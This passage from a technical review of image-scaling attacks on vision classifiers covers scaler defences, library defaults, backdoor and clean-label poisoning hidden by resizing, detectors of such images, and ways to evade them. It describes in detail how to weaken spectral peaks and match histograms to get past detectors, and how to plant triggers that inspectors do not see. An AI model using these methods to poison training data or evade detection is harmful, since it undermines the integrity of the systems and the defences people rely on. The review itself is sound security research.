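The claim is well supported for area scaling, because the amount of visible damage follows from the averaging. The case for the median filter is weaker. The researchers prove that their attack on it makes the smallest possible change, but only for windows that do not overlap. The filter's windows overlap by design, so one altered pixel can influence several medians, which a cleverer attack might exploit. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot give a general bound, because the required change depends on the source and target. Their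 experiments suggest that it is large for realistic pictures.

Some attacks fall outside this model. An attacker might search for errors in the classifier as well as the scaler, or use a picture whose message appears even when the scaling is correct. An image may also shrink more than once, for example if an app makes a smaller copy before uploading it. If the first step copies single pixels and only the second averages, the attack has already succeeded before the image reaches the repaired scaler.

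Area scaling also does not prevent the reverse problem, in which a person sees something that the model never receives. Raising one pixel in a block by 20 levels and lowering another by 20 leaves the block's average unchanged. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that area scaling is equivalent to Pillow's box filter at the whole-number ratios they studied, and the box filter allowed such exact cancellations at every ratio they managed to reconstruct. Lanczos scaling did better. When it halves an image, the smallest pattern that cancels out away from the borders would require a change of 63,150 brightness levels, and only 255 are available. Area scaling's even weights stop an attacker from planting a picture but make it easier to hide one from the model. No filter the researchers tested ruled out hidden marks at every ratio.

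### Library defaults since the attack became known

Most programmers never choose a scaling method, so the default matters more than the options. The relevant setting is usually called anti-aliasing. When it is on, the window widens with the scaling ratio, as it does in Pillow.

The clearest change came in torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch. It accepts images as Pillow objects or as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. It has long applied anti-aliasing to bilinear and bicubic scaling of Pillow images, regardless of the setting. For tensors, older PyTorch documentation lists anti-aliasing as off by default. According to the current page, PyTorch's *Resize*, it has been on by default for both since version 0.17, released in early 2024. The stated reason is consistency between the two image types, not security. Programmers can still turn it off for tensors, and it has no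 effect on nearest-neighbour scaling.

By contrast, TensorFlow 2.0 offered anti-aliasing but left it off by default, and TensorFlow still listed it as off in July 2024. According to the September 2025 documentation of *tf.image.resize*, the window widens only when the option is on. As of July 2025, anti-aliasing was also off by default in keras3's *op_image_resize*, part of the R interface to the Keras library.

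OpenCV has no such switch for its ordinary methods, so a programmer who wants protection has to choose area scaling. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, found that the bicubic and Lanczos methods in OpenCV 5.0.0 still have fixed windows. OpenCV's bilinear method also has a fixed window, and *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, uses that method for a test that requires scaling without anti-aliasing.

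Pillow changed its default resizing method from nearest-neighbour to bicubic in version 7.0, released in January 2020. This removed the vulnerability for programmers who call its resize function directly without specifying a method.

| Software | Earlier default when shrinking | Default in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| torchvision, Pillow images | bilinear, anti-aliased | bilinear, anti-aliased |
| torchvision, tensors | bilinear, not anti-aliased | bilinear, anti-aliased |
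| TensorFlow | bilinear, not anti-aliased | bilinear, not anti-aliased |
| OpenCV | bilinear, fixed window | bilinear, fixed window |
| Pillow, called directly | nearest-neighbour | bicubic, anti-aliased |

Knowing which library and version a program uses is not enough to tell whether it is protected, because a developer may have overridden the library's default to match older results.

### The cost in speed

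A scaler that uses every pixel requires more computation. Area scaling reads the whole photograph, whereas nearest-neighbour scaling reads only one pixel per output pixel. The median filter's computation per output pixel also grows with the square of the scaling ratio, while the random filter's stays constant.

Quiring and colleagues timed the methods on 2,000 images, using a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Area scaling and both filters were noticeably slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but the filters were still almost ten times faster than one pass through the classifier VGG19. The extra time is therefore minor for a system that runs a network as large as VGG19 on each image. Scaling would take a larger share of the total time with a small model on a phone or a camera.

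Speed comparisons may encourage people to leave anti-aliasing off. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* disables it in torchvision and in NVIDIA's loading library DALI for its crop-and-resize tests. It uses an affine transformation in Pillow because Pillow's ordinary resize function always smooths. This makes the libraries easier to compare, but the resulting speeds are for the fast, unprotected configuration.

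### The cost in accuracy

A model learns from images produced by a particular scaler, including the jagged edges or slight blur that scaler leaves. Replacing the scaler later changes every input a little, even when no one is attacking.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how much this matters to a neural network. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators. It is calculated by running two sets of pictures through the Inception V3 network and comparing the statistics of the features the network extracts. Two identical sets score 0. The researchers shrank the same photographs of faces from 1024×1024 to 299×299 pixels with different software and compared each result with Pillow's bicubic version:

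| Method | FID | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 45.7 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 37.7 |
| PyTorch bilinear (tensors, 2021) | 4.36 | 37.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 35.2 |

Whether the software widened its window mattered far more than which kernel it used. The pixel differences were small, about 3 brightness levels for TensorFlow and PyTorch, but they had a large effect on the network. Artificial faces from the generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against the real ones when Pillow's bicubic method shrank both sets. By this measure, changing the scaler made a bigger difference to the real photographs than replacing them with artificial faces.

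FID measures a shift in features, and a classifier can give the same label despite such a shift. The closest measurement for labels comes from *SysNoise*, which recorded an accuracy loss of under two percentage points for ResNet-50 and Swin-Tiny when the resizing method changed. The test covered eleven methods from Pillow and OpenCV, from nearest-neighbour to area scaling, so it does not isolate the accuracy lost by switching to a safe one. It does suggest that this loss is modest for ordinary photographs. The median filter avoids most of the problem because the model still receives images from the scaler it was trained with.

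The loss also depends on which scaler was used in training. According to *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, PyTorch's official example code trains with Pillow's bilinear method. That method produces anti-aliased images, so the fix should bring these models' inputs closer to their training data. It should move inputs further from the training data of a model trained on OpenCV's output, which may therefore need some retraining. Choosing a method with the same name in another library does not guarantee a match, since *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found clear differences between libraries even when the method names were the same.

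For some data, smoothing removes information the model needs. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) turns series of measurements into greyscale images and resizes them for an image model. Nearest-neighbour scaling gave the highest accuracy, beating bilinear and bicubic scaling with or without anti-aliasing. The researchers suspect this is because it preserves the original values. Their resizing may enlarge images as well as shrink them, so the result is only indirect evidence about shrinking.

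Better scaling can make a system look worse on a benchmark. When Parmar and colleagues scaled the real and generated faces with the same method, StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 with Pillow's bicubic scaling, 2.75 with TensorFlow's bilinear scaling and 2.68 with nearest-neighbour scaling. Lower scores are better, so a team that repaired its scaler would have seen its score worsen even though the generator had not changed. The researchers think this happens because anti-aliased images preserve more detail, which makes differences between real and generated faces easier to measure.

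## Triggers hidden in training images, and the detectors built to find them

As mentioned earlier, a scaling attack can hide a backdoor's trigger from people who inspect the training images.

*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) tests this with BadNets, a common backdoor method that adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabels them as the attacker's chosen class. The source image is the clean training image, and the target is a small copy of it with the trigger added.

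### Two ways to poison a dataset

The researchers trained their model on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Because the model also took 32×32 inputs, they first enlarged the pictures to 256×256 so that preprocessing would shrink them. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner. When 5% of the training images contained it, the attack succeeded almost every time, and the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate.

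An attacker who hides the trigger during training can still use it openly afterwards. For example, someone could hide a pattern in photographs of road signs and later put a sticker with that pattern on a real sign.

The second experiment used clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels unchanged. Here the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture Z, such as a dog that it should call a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of Z into several pictures X of cats:

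X′ = α · Z + (1 − α) · X, with α = 0.3.

A person can normally see the dog in the blended pictures. A scaling attack hides it by using X as the source and X′ as the target, so the dog appears only after the image is shrunk. In tests on 50 pairs of classes, the hidden version worked almost as well as the visible one.

Blending also requires smaller changes. If a pixel's brightness is 100 in the cat picture and 200 in the dog picture, its brightness in the blend is 130, so the attacker raises it by only 30. A black square on a light background needs changes of 200 or more, all in one corner. Quiring and Rieck found that the square left unusual noise, which a quick check would probably miss, while the blended dog was not noticeable even on closer inspection.

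The set-up favoured the attacker, because shrinking 256 pixels to 32 gives a whole-number ratio of 8, at which TensorFlow's bilinear method in effect copies one pixel in 64. The backdoor version hides the square but not the false label, so a frog labelled "truck" still looks wrong to anyone who checks.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

An attacker can avoid visibly false labels by hiding an entirely different picture in each training image. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe this attack on face recognition in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*. The source is a photograph of an administrator, labelled with the administrator's name, and the target is a photograph of someone else wearing a certain pair of glasses. An inspector sees the administrator's face with the correct name, but the model receives pictures of various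 people in the same glasses, all labelled as the administrator, and learns to recognise anyone who wears them as the administrator.

An ordinary scaling attack works at only one input size, but people use popular models at several (for ResNet, from 112 to 560 pixels). An attacker who does not know which size the victim will choose needs a separate set of poisoned images for each, so covering three sizes means poisoning 3% of the data instead of 1%. Wang and colleagues avoided this by hiding up to five targets of different sizes in one source image. In their face-recognition test, six such images were enough to plant the backdoor, whichever of the targeted sizes the victim used.

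*TransCAB* (2022) extends the method to object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a scene. The trigger is an ordinary T-shirt, and the attacker wants the detector to miss its wearer. The target is a scene with a person in the T-shirt, and the source is a larger picture of the same scene without that person. Every box is correct for the picture the inspector sees. After shrinking, the person appears without a box, so the detector learns to treat people in this T-shirt as background. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in real-world scenes, with 0.14% of the training data poisoned.

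These attacks assume that inspectors look at the full-size images. *TransCAB* justifies this assumption by noting that resizing is automatic and that the resized dimensions depend on the model. An inspector looking at the shrunken copies would have a good chance of noticing the wrong face or the extra person.

### What people notice

Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, asked 78 people, most of them students, to work out why a classifier for cats and dogs was performing badly. They showed the participants training images containing scaling attacks, which they had made more visible than usual. Most participants suspected the training images, but only two said someone had tampered with them, and five mentioned noise. Some complained that "the dogs had too many cat features", so they had apparently noticed traces of the hidden pictures without suspecting an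 attack.

The researchers then explained scaling attacks and showed the participants seven more images, three of which were attack images. On average, participants flagged 57% of the attack images and 37% of the harmless ones. The participants averaged less than five months of industry experience, so professional reviewers might do better.

A safe scaler would neutralise most of these manipulations. If one pixel in each block of 64 drops from 240 to 0, area scaling returns about 236, and the black square almost disappears. But without a detector to find them, the poisoned images would stay in the collection, along with any false labels, and could still harm someone who later used them with a vulnerable scaler.

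### The first detectors

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed two detectors that shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurred but stays recognisable, whereas an attack image turns into the target image.

The histogram check converts both pictures to greyscale, counts the pixels at each of the 256 brightness levels, and measures how similar the two lists of counts are. The colour-scattering check also uses the pixels' positions. For each brightness level, it calculates the pixels' average distance from the centre of the image, then compares the two lists of averages.

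Quiring and Rieck tested both detectors on their poisoned images. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the histogram check caught 94.5% of the images with a blended picture, and colour scattering caught 48.2%. Neither could reliably find the black squares, because a small square hardly changes the overall counts or averages.

The researchers then adapted the attack to evade the histogram check, which ignores where pixels are. They adjusted the target's brightness levels until their distribution resembled the source's, then hid the adjusted target. Shrinking and enlarging the attack image still produced a different picture, but one with a similar histogram. They also made more attack images than they needed and kept those that matched best. Both checks detected markedly fewer attack images, while the poisoning worked almost as well as before.

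Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three checks and let the majority decide:

1. Shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. The comparison uses either the mean squared error (MSE) or SSIM, a measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure.
2. Replace each pixel with the darkest one in a small window, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and compare the result with the original.
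3. Compute the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly each wave pattern contributes to the image, and count the bright spots. An ordinary photograph usually has one, in the middle, and an attack image has several.

The researchers set the thresholds on one collection of images and tested them on another, using 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images. The combined checks classified 99.9% of the images correctly, or 99.8% when the researchers set the thresholds using ordinary images alone. Each check took at most about 0.2 seconds per image.

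All the attack images came from the code that Xiao and colleagues had released, and each one hid a whole picture. Kim and colleagues argued that fooling several checks at once would be hard for an attacker, but they did not test this. They examined attack images that the checks had missed and found that commercial image services mostly failed to recognise the hidden target. This is weak evidence of security, because the checks missed those images by accident, which shows little about what an attacker could achieve on purpose.

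### Why a scaling attack leaves peaks

A scaling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, which produces peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. A defender who knows the image sizes can calculate where the peaks will be.

Take a single row of m pixels that the software shrinks to m′ pixels, with a whole-number ratio β = m/m′, and suppose the attacker adds the same amount d to every β-th pixel. The discrete Fourier transform gives the strength of the wave that completes u cycles along the row. For the attacker's change alone, this is

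F(u) = d · Σ e^(−2πi·u·l/m′), summed over l = 0, 1, …, m′ − 1.

If u is a multiple of m′, every term in the sum equals 1, and the result is d · m′. For every other whole number u, the terms sum to zero. So when a row of 896 pixels shrinks to 224, all the added change is in waves whose number of cycles is a multiple of 224.

The same happens along the columns. With the slowest waves in the middle of the spectrum, at position (cₘ, cₙ), the peaks for an output of m′ × n′ pixels are at

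(cₘ + k₁ · m′, cₙ + k₂ · n′),

where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers between minus half and plus half the scaling ratio in each direction. For an 896×896 image that shrinks to 224×224, this gives 15 peaks besides the one in the middle, which every photograph has.

In a real attack, the changes vary from pixel to pixel, which spreads each peak around its expected position. If the ratio is not a whole number, the intervals between changed pixels alternate, which adds weaker peaks alongside the main ones. Moving a trigger to another corner does not move the peaks, but shrinking it weakens them because fewer pixels contribute.

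In 2023, Quiring, Müller and Rieck introduced two detectors that use these positions. Their peak-spectrum method averages the spectrum in small windows around the expected positions and checks how that average ranks against the rest of the spectrum. Their peak-distance method divides the spectrum into sections, one for each expected peak, and measures how far the strongest point in each section is from the expected peak. The older method counts bright spots regardless of position, so it can confuse an attack with a regular pattern in the scene, such as a car's radiator grille.

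### Nineteen methods on the same images

The 2023 study compared 19 detection methods, including the older ones. The researchers made 585 attack images for each of seven combinations of library and scaling method, and kept only those that met both objectives. They set each method's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% on half of the images and tested it on the other half. In a second test, the attack added only a 225-pixel black box, which covered less than 0.5% of the shrunken image.

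Besides the frequency methods, the researchers tested spatial methods, which work directly on the pixels. Some shrink and enlarge the image as before. Others clean it with the median filter from the 2020 defence and check how much it changes. For small triggers, they made this comparison one patch at a time and looked for an unusually large change.

| Method | Type | Accuracy, whole image changed (%) | Accuracy, small trigger (%) |
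|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | frequency | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Peak spectrum | frequency | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Median filter, whole image | spatial | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Histogram | spatial | 98.9 | 50.4 |
| Median filter, by patch | spatial | 96.5 | 76.4 |
| Colour scattering | spatial | 55.9 | 51.6 |
| Count of bright spots | frequency | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Half of the test images were unmodified, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 50% accurate. For small triggers, the study reports a detection rate of 90% for the frequency methods and at least three out of four attacks for the spatial ones, but these figures are the accuracies in the table, which also count unmodified images classified correctly. They imply that the peak-spectrum method detected about 81% of the attacks and the patch method about 54%.

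Counting bright spots, the method that had scored 98.9% in the *Decamouflage* tests, detected no attacks here. The reason is unclear. Regular patterns in ordinary photographs would explain false alarms but not missed attacks. Choosing the threshold from the data raised the method's accuracy to 76.7% for whole-image attacks.

In 2023, Quiring and his co-authors also found a probable error in the earlier work. Kim and colleagues had recommended the MSE and rejected the peak signal-to-noise ratio as ineffective. But that ratio is calculated directly from the MSE, so the two must separate ordinary images from attack images equally well. Quiring and his co-authors suspect an integer overflow in Kim and colleagues' evaluation.

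The two new frequency methods also detected blended pictures like those in the clean-label attack with 99.7% accuracy. The median filter reached 93.5% and the histogram check 92.5%.

For small triggers, the best method depended on the scaler. With bicubic scaling, the attacker must change more pixels than with nearest-neighbour scaling, which strengthens the peaks but gives the median filter more to reconstruct. In TensorFlow, switching from nearest-neighbour to bicubic raised the accuracy of the peak-spectrum method from 84.8% to 93.5% and lowered that of the patch method from 86.2% to 62.0%. Using a rainbow-coloured box as the trigger reduced the accuracy of the peak-spectrum method to 78.8%. The defender did not need to know the trigger in advance, because setting the threshold with a different trigger made almost no difference.

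At these rates, if 140 of a dataset's 100,000 images contained a small hidden trigger (the poisoning rate in *TransCAB*), the peak-spectrum method would flag about 113 of them, along with roughly 1,070 harmless images. A person could check the shrunken copies of all the flagged images in a few hours. The 27 poisoned images it missed would be a bigger problem, because Wang and colleagues needed only six.

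### When the attacker knows the detector

The researchers then attacked their own frequency methods. To fool the peak-spectrum method, they computed the spectrum of an attack image, weakened the windows around the expected peaks and converted the result back into an image. To fool the peak-distance method, they added a stronger peak in the corners of each section, so that the strongest point was no longer in the expected place.

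The table gives the share of attacks caught, calculated from the reported accuracies. The success rate is the share of the original attack's five most likely labels that remained. For small triggers, it is instead how often the backdoor put the attacker's class among the top five. Similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the attack image and the source, where 25 decibels is a strong match and 15 is a failure.

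| Attack | Attacks caught | Success rate | Similarity (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no evasion (peak spectrum) | about 100% | 100% | 23.5 |
| Whole image, peaks weakened to 20% | about 45% | 84% | 18.0 |
| Whole image, mild extra peaks | about 43% | 99% | 19.4 |
| Small trigger, no evasion (peak spectrum) | about 81% | 78% | 43.7 |
| Small trigger, peaks weakened to 20% | about 23% | 77% | 34.4 |
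| Small trigger, peaks erased | none | 78% | 32.8 |
| Small trigger, mild extra peaks | none | 83% | 22.8 |

When the attacker hides a whole picture, evading detection reduces the images' brightness and contrast. With a small trigger, the attacker can erase the peaks completely while keeping the same success rate and a close match to the source. A defender could instead look for the conspicuous gaps that erased peaks leave in the spectrum, but an attacker can avoid these gaps by weakening the peaks less.

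Ordinary JPEG compression helps hide small triggers. At a quality setting of 50, the peak-distance method caught only about 38% of them, and the backdoor still worked 74% of the time. The same compression cut the success rate to 24% for attacks that hid a whole picture.

The peak-distance method's perfect score was therefore a poor guide to its security, because a test on existing attack code measures how well a detector recognises that code's output. A scaling attack has to change the values that the scaler reads, but the peaks are a by-product that an attacker can weaken or mask.

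The spatial methods rely more directly on what the attack has to do. The 2023 study argues, without new experiments, that they withstand adaptive attacks. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, usually several times, so the attacker has no ignored pixels in which to hide the original picture again. For the median filter, the study relies on the 2020 experiments, in which attempts to fool the filter left visible traces.

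The argument is convincing for attacks that hide an unrelated picture, provided the detector compares the images pixel by pixel. It does not hold for the histogram check, another spatial method, which Quiring and Rieck had already fooled. The researchers concede that an attacker might spread a small trigger over several patches. An attacker can also pick a source that closely resembles the target. *TransCAB* does this with its matching scenes, and the paper reports that a state-of-the-art detector of scaling attacks was ineffective against its images, mainly because of this resemblance.

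The 2023 study recommends using both kinds of detector together. In the test without evasion, the peak-spectrum and patch methods together caught 86% of the small triggers with a 2% false-alarm rate, counting an alarm from either one. The peak-spectrum method alone did about as well at a similar false-alarm rate, so the reason to combine them is to make evasion harder. But if an attacker erases the peaks, the defender is left with the patch method, which found only about 54% of small triggers without evasion.

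## Attacking the scaler and the classifier together

The scaling attacks in the earlier sections all make the scaler output a chosen picture, or at least a chosen patch. This takes large changes to some pixels, which the defences from 2020 either undo or make visible. An attacker who only wants a wrong label needs much smaller changes, and can use a weak scaler to hide an adversarial example instead of a picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, built such an attack and found that four of five scaling defences failed to stop it.

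### Searching with only the system's answers

Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit images and see the resulting label, but not the model or its confidence scores. Researchers call this a decision-based attack. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an early version, which starts from an image so heavily altered that the system already mislabels it, then reduces the change while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump, a later method that Gao and colleagues built on, repeats three steps:

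1. Move the altered image towards the original until the label is about to become correct again.
2. Add many patterns of random noise to this borderline image and record the label each time. Average the patterns, with a plus sign where the label is wrong and a minus sign where it is right. The result points roughly in the direction in which the system errs most easily.
3. Take a step in that direction and start again.

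A scaler makes the second step inefficient. If the scaler copies only one pixel in 16, noise on the other 15 doesn't affect the label but still enters the average and makes the altered image look worse.

Gao and colleagues therefore drew the noise at the model's input size and projected it back onto the large image. If X is the large image and u the small noise pattern, the large noise pattern is the gradient

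∇ᵤ ‖scale(X + U) − (scale(X) + u)‖₂², taken with respect to U.

For a scaler with weight matrix M, this equals −2Mᵀu at U = 0. Each noise value goes to the pixels the scaler reads, in proportion to their weights, and the ignored pixels get none. When a filter cleans the image before scaling, "scale" covers both steps, so the attacker searches through the filter, the scaler and the classifier as one function.

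The attacker could also find an adversarial example for the classifier first and then hide it with an ordinary scaling attack. This two-stage attack worked much worse than the joint attack, because adversarial examples found through queries barely cross the decision boundary, and small errors in hiding them can restore the correct label. Without a defence, the joint attack did better with 5,000 queries than the two-stage attack did with 20,000.

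### How much a weak scaler helps

The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet pictures at 672×672 pixels, OpenCV's bilinear scaling and a ResNet-50 classifier with 224×224 inputs. They also attacked the classifier alone with 224×224 pictures for comparison. They measured each change by its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with brightness from 0 to 1) and divided it by the scaling ratio to make the two image sizes comparable. They counted an attack as successful if the result was at most 1.0.

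| Target of the attack | Success, 10,000 queries | Success, 20,000 queries | Median scaled change, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 33% | 53% | 0.94 |
| With weak scaler, ordinary noise | 36% | 60% | 0.82 |
| With weak scaler, projected noise | 74% | 90% | 0.28 |
| With median filter, attack not adapted to it | 19% | 34% | 2.31 |
| With median filter, adapted attack | 39% | 67% | 0.68 |

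Most of the attacker's gain follows from geometry. At a ratio of 3, OpenCV's bilinear method in effect copies one pixel in nine. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels disturbs the classifier as much as in a direct attack, without changing the other eight ninths of the image. The same disturbance spread over every pixel of the large image would have three times the norm, so the scaled change should fall by a factor equal to the scaling ratio.

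A second experiment, on photographs of faces, fits this closely. After 20,000 queries, the median scaled change was 3.58 for the classifier alone, 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5. The reductions were therefore by factors of 3.1 and 5.1. Both ratios are odd whole numbers, which are the most favourable kind for an attack on OpenCV, so most other ratios would probably help the attacker somewhat less.

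### Why the median filter and the detectors failed

An attacker can easily shift the output of the median filter from 2020 slightly, but making it return a very different value is hard. If a window has the brightness values 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44, the median is 40. The attacker can raise it to 42 by adding 2 to the middle pixel, whereas raising the average by 2 would take a total change of 10. The median filter is therefore weakest against the small shifts that an adversarial example needs, at least where the picture has some texture. In an even area, the attacker would still have to change more than half of the pixels in the window.

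The median filter did hinder the original search. If three pixels have values 1, 2 and 3, brightening the middle one raises the median only until it reaches 3. Gao and colleagues instead estimated the filter's response with a weighted average of the values near the median, which spreads the change over several pixels. This raised the success rate from 34% to 67%.

The paper describes the median filter as a failure because the filtered system was still easier to attack than the classifier alone. The filter lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 67%, compared with 53% for the classifier alone, so it removed over half of the advantage that the weak scaler gave attackers.

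The other three defenses that failed were the detection checks by Kim and colleagues. Gao and colleagues did not need to design their images to evade these checks, because the changes were so small that the scores for attack images and ordinary images overlapped and the spectra showed no extra bright spots. The 2023 detectors, which look for peaks at calculated positions, did not exist yet. The attack would still produce such peaks, because its changes sit on the scaler's grid, but they would be much fainter than those of a hidden picture.

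Only the random filter withstood the attack. Because it picks replacement pixels at random, every pixel in the window counts equally on average, as in area scaling. Gao and colleagues calculated this average in advance and attacked it directly, but this worked no better than attacking the classifier alone. The filter also withstood a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the system.

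### The test on Tencent's service

The researchers also attacked Tencent's image analysis service, which, according to the 2019 study, used OpenCV's bilinear scaling. They chose photographs that the service labelled with a score above 50% and counted an attack as successful if it lowered that label's score below 10% with a scaled change of at most 2.0. The attack itself used only the labels. With 3,000 queries per image, which cost $1.18, the joint attack succeeded 51.7% of the time and the ordinary attack 21.8%.

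The researchers say they tested 100 images, which would give whole-number percentages, but the reported figures match 30 successes out of 58 and 12 out of 55, so the samples were probably smaller. The difference between the two success rates is still large and suggests that this service had a weak scaler, even though Tencent had confirmed the problem in 2019 and begun working on a fix.

### Why the 2020 repair still stands

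The joint attack changes the shrunken image slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the original photograph. An ordinary scaling attack has to make the shrunken image look like a chosen target.

In the 2020 tests, an attacker who spread the change evenly had to alter pixels by about 95 brightness levels to get a picture through area scaling. By comparison, a scaled change of 0.28 is about 0.2 levels per pixel, if the norm covers all three colour channels.

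Area scaling still does what Quiring and colleagues designed it to do. To shift the average of a block of β² pixels by d, the attacker needs a change with a norm of at least βd. Dividing by the scaling ratio β gives d, the same as a direct attack on the classifier needs. Area scaling therefore makes the classifier neither easier nor harder to fool. In white-box tests, Gao and colleagues confirmed that neither OpenCV's area scaling nor Pillow's bilinear scaling made the attack stronger.

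They conclude that operators should use a safe scaler rather than add a filter to a weak one, despite the costs of switching.

### Attacks that ignore the resize

Gao and colleagues used knowledge of the scaler to strengthen an attack. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much less effective an attack is without such knowledge. They attacked a ResNet-18 classifier with 5,000 queries per image and recorded the average norm of the change, this time without dividing by the scaling ratio.

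Preprocessing wastes an attacker's queries because it turns many different inputs into the same output. Cropping is the simplest case. If the software crops a 256×256 image to 224×224, the outer 23% of the pixels never reach the classifier. Attackers who altered these pixels anyway made changes 8% to 16% larger than necessary.

Resizing costs them far more. For nearest-neighbour scaling from 1024×1024 to 224×224, the figures for HopSkipJump are as follows. The last column divides the norm by the scaling ratio of 4.57, as Gao and colleagues did:

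| Attack | Average change | Divided by the scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| On the classifier alone | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| On the whole system, ignoring the resize | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| On the whole system, taking the resize into account | 3.7 | 0.8 |

The attack that ignored the resize produced a change of 28.5 with its default settings and 16.5 with the best settings the researchers found. In a related test with up to 50,000 queries, progress levelled off after about 10,000, and this attack never matched the one that accounted for the resize.

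The table shows how easily an evaluator can overestimate a system's robustness. Someone who tests this system with an ordinary attack and measures the total change will conclude that it is more than four times as robust as the classifier alone. If they adjust for image size, the two will look equally robust. But by the adjusted measure, the system is less than a quarter as robust as the classifier, because an informed attacker can reach the classifier by changing a small share of the pixels.

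To take the resize into account, the researchers submitted images that already had the classifier's input size, so the scaler left them unchanged. They ran an ordinary attack on these small images and then calculated the smallest change to the large image that would produce the same result:

A = S + M⁺(x′ − x).

Here S is the large original image, x is its shrunken version, x′ is the small adversarial image, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the scaling matrix. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest solution directly, whereas Xiao and colleagues had solved a similar problem in 2019 with hundreds of separate optimisations. The formula ignores the limits on pixel brightness, but these matter less when the changes are tiny.

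With bilinear scaling, this reduced the average change from 25.5 to 6.0. That is still above 3.6, because the attacker has to alter up to four pixels for each output pixel instead of one.

Rounding and compression need a different approach because the attacker cannot skip them. The researchers first passed the random noise through the preprocessing, which favours patterns that survive it. They then used a smooth approximation of the preprocessing to work out how to change the original image. For images rounded to 16 brightness levels, this reduced the average change from 9.7 to 3.1.

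According to the abstract, informed attacks are as effective as attacks on the model alone. This holds for cropping and nearest-neighbour scaling, but less well for more complicated preprocessing. When the system resized, cropped and then compressed the image, an attack meant to produce a particular wrong label still needed a change of 153.7, down from 283.1. Neural-network compression also kept much of its effect.

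### Working out the preprocessing

An attacker can find out what the preprocessing does by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues first take any two images that the system labels differently and repeatedly mix them until the pair differs by one brightness level in a single pixel but still receives different labels. This takes about 40 queries.

Suppose the attacker guesses that the system uses nearest-neighbour scaling to 224×224. The attacker changes many of the pixels that this scaler would ignore in both images, then submits them again. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two inputs as before, so the labels still differ. If the guess is wrong, some of the changes reach the classifier and will probably push both images to the same side of the boundary, so the labels match. Repeating the test with other changes reduces the risk of accepting a wrong guess.

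The researchers tried this on randomly chosen classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where they could check the answers against published settings. They needed an average of 49 queries to identify the resizing among commonly used settings, 52 for the crop and 70 for the JPEG quality. Allowing any input size from 200 to 800 pixels raised the average for resizing to 632. The attacker makes these queries only once per system, whereas the attack itself used 5,000 queries for every image. Keeping the preprocessing secret is therefore a weak defence if outsiders can query the system freely.

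### Compression and blur as defences

Some researchers have added preprocessing as a defense, hoping to remove adversarial changes before they reach the model. *Shield* (2018) uses JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. It retrains several copies of the model on compressed images and combines their predictions. It also compresses different parts of each incoming image at random quality levels. The paper reports that the defense stopped up to 94% of black-box attacks, where the attacker cannot see inside the model, and 98% of gray-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge.

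White-box attacks are a harder test. They usually rely on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Compression rounds numbers, and a rounded value stays the same under most small changes but jumps under others. This makes its gradient useless. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls such gradients "shattered". Random preprocessing instead makes the gradient change every time.

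Neither problem removes the adversarial examples, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get around both. An attacker can run the real preprocessing forwards but use a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients. If a step barely changes the picture, the approximation can simply assume that it changes nothing. If the preprocessing is random, the attacker averages over many draws. The researchers examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They did not test *Shield* directly, but Sitawarin and colleagues, whose review also covers later work, describe preprocessing defences as largely ineffective against white-box attacks.

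In their experiments, JPEG compression misleadingly appeared to protect the classifier against an attacker who sees only labels. HopSkipJump needed an average change of 3.6 without compression and 9.2 with compression at a quality of 60. Once they adapted the attack, it needed only 1.5, so the compressed system was easier to fool than the classifier alone. One possible reason is that rounding turns a tiny change near a threshold into a full step.

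Preprocessing may still help against attackers who can only send queries. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which small amounts of random noise hindered all decision-based attacks of the time.

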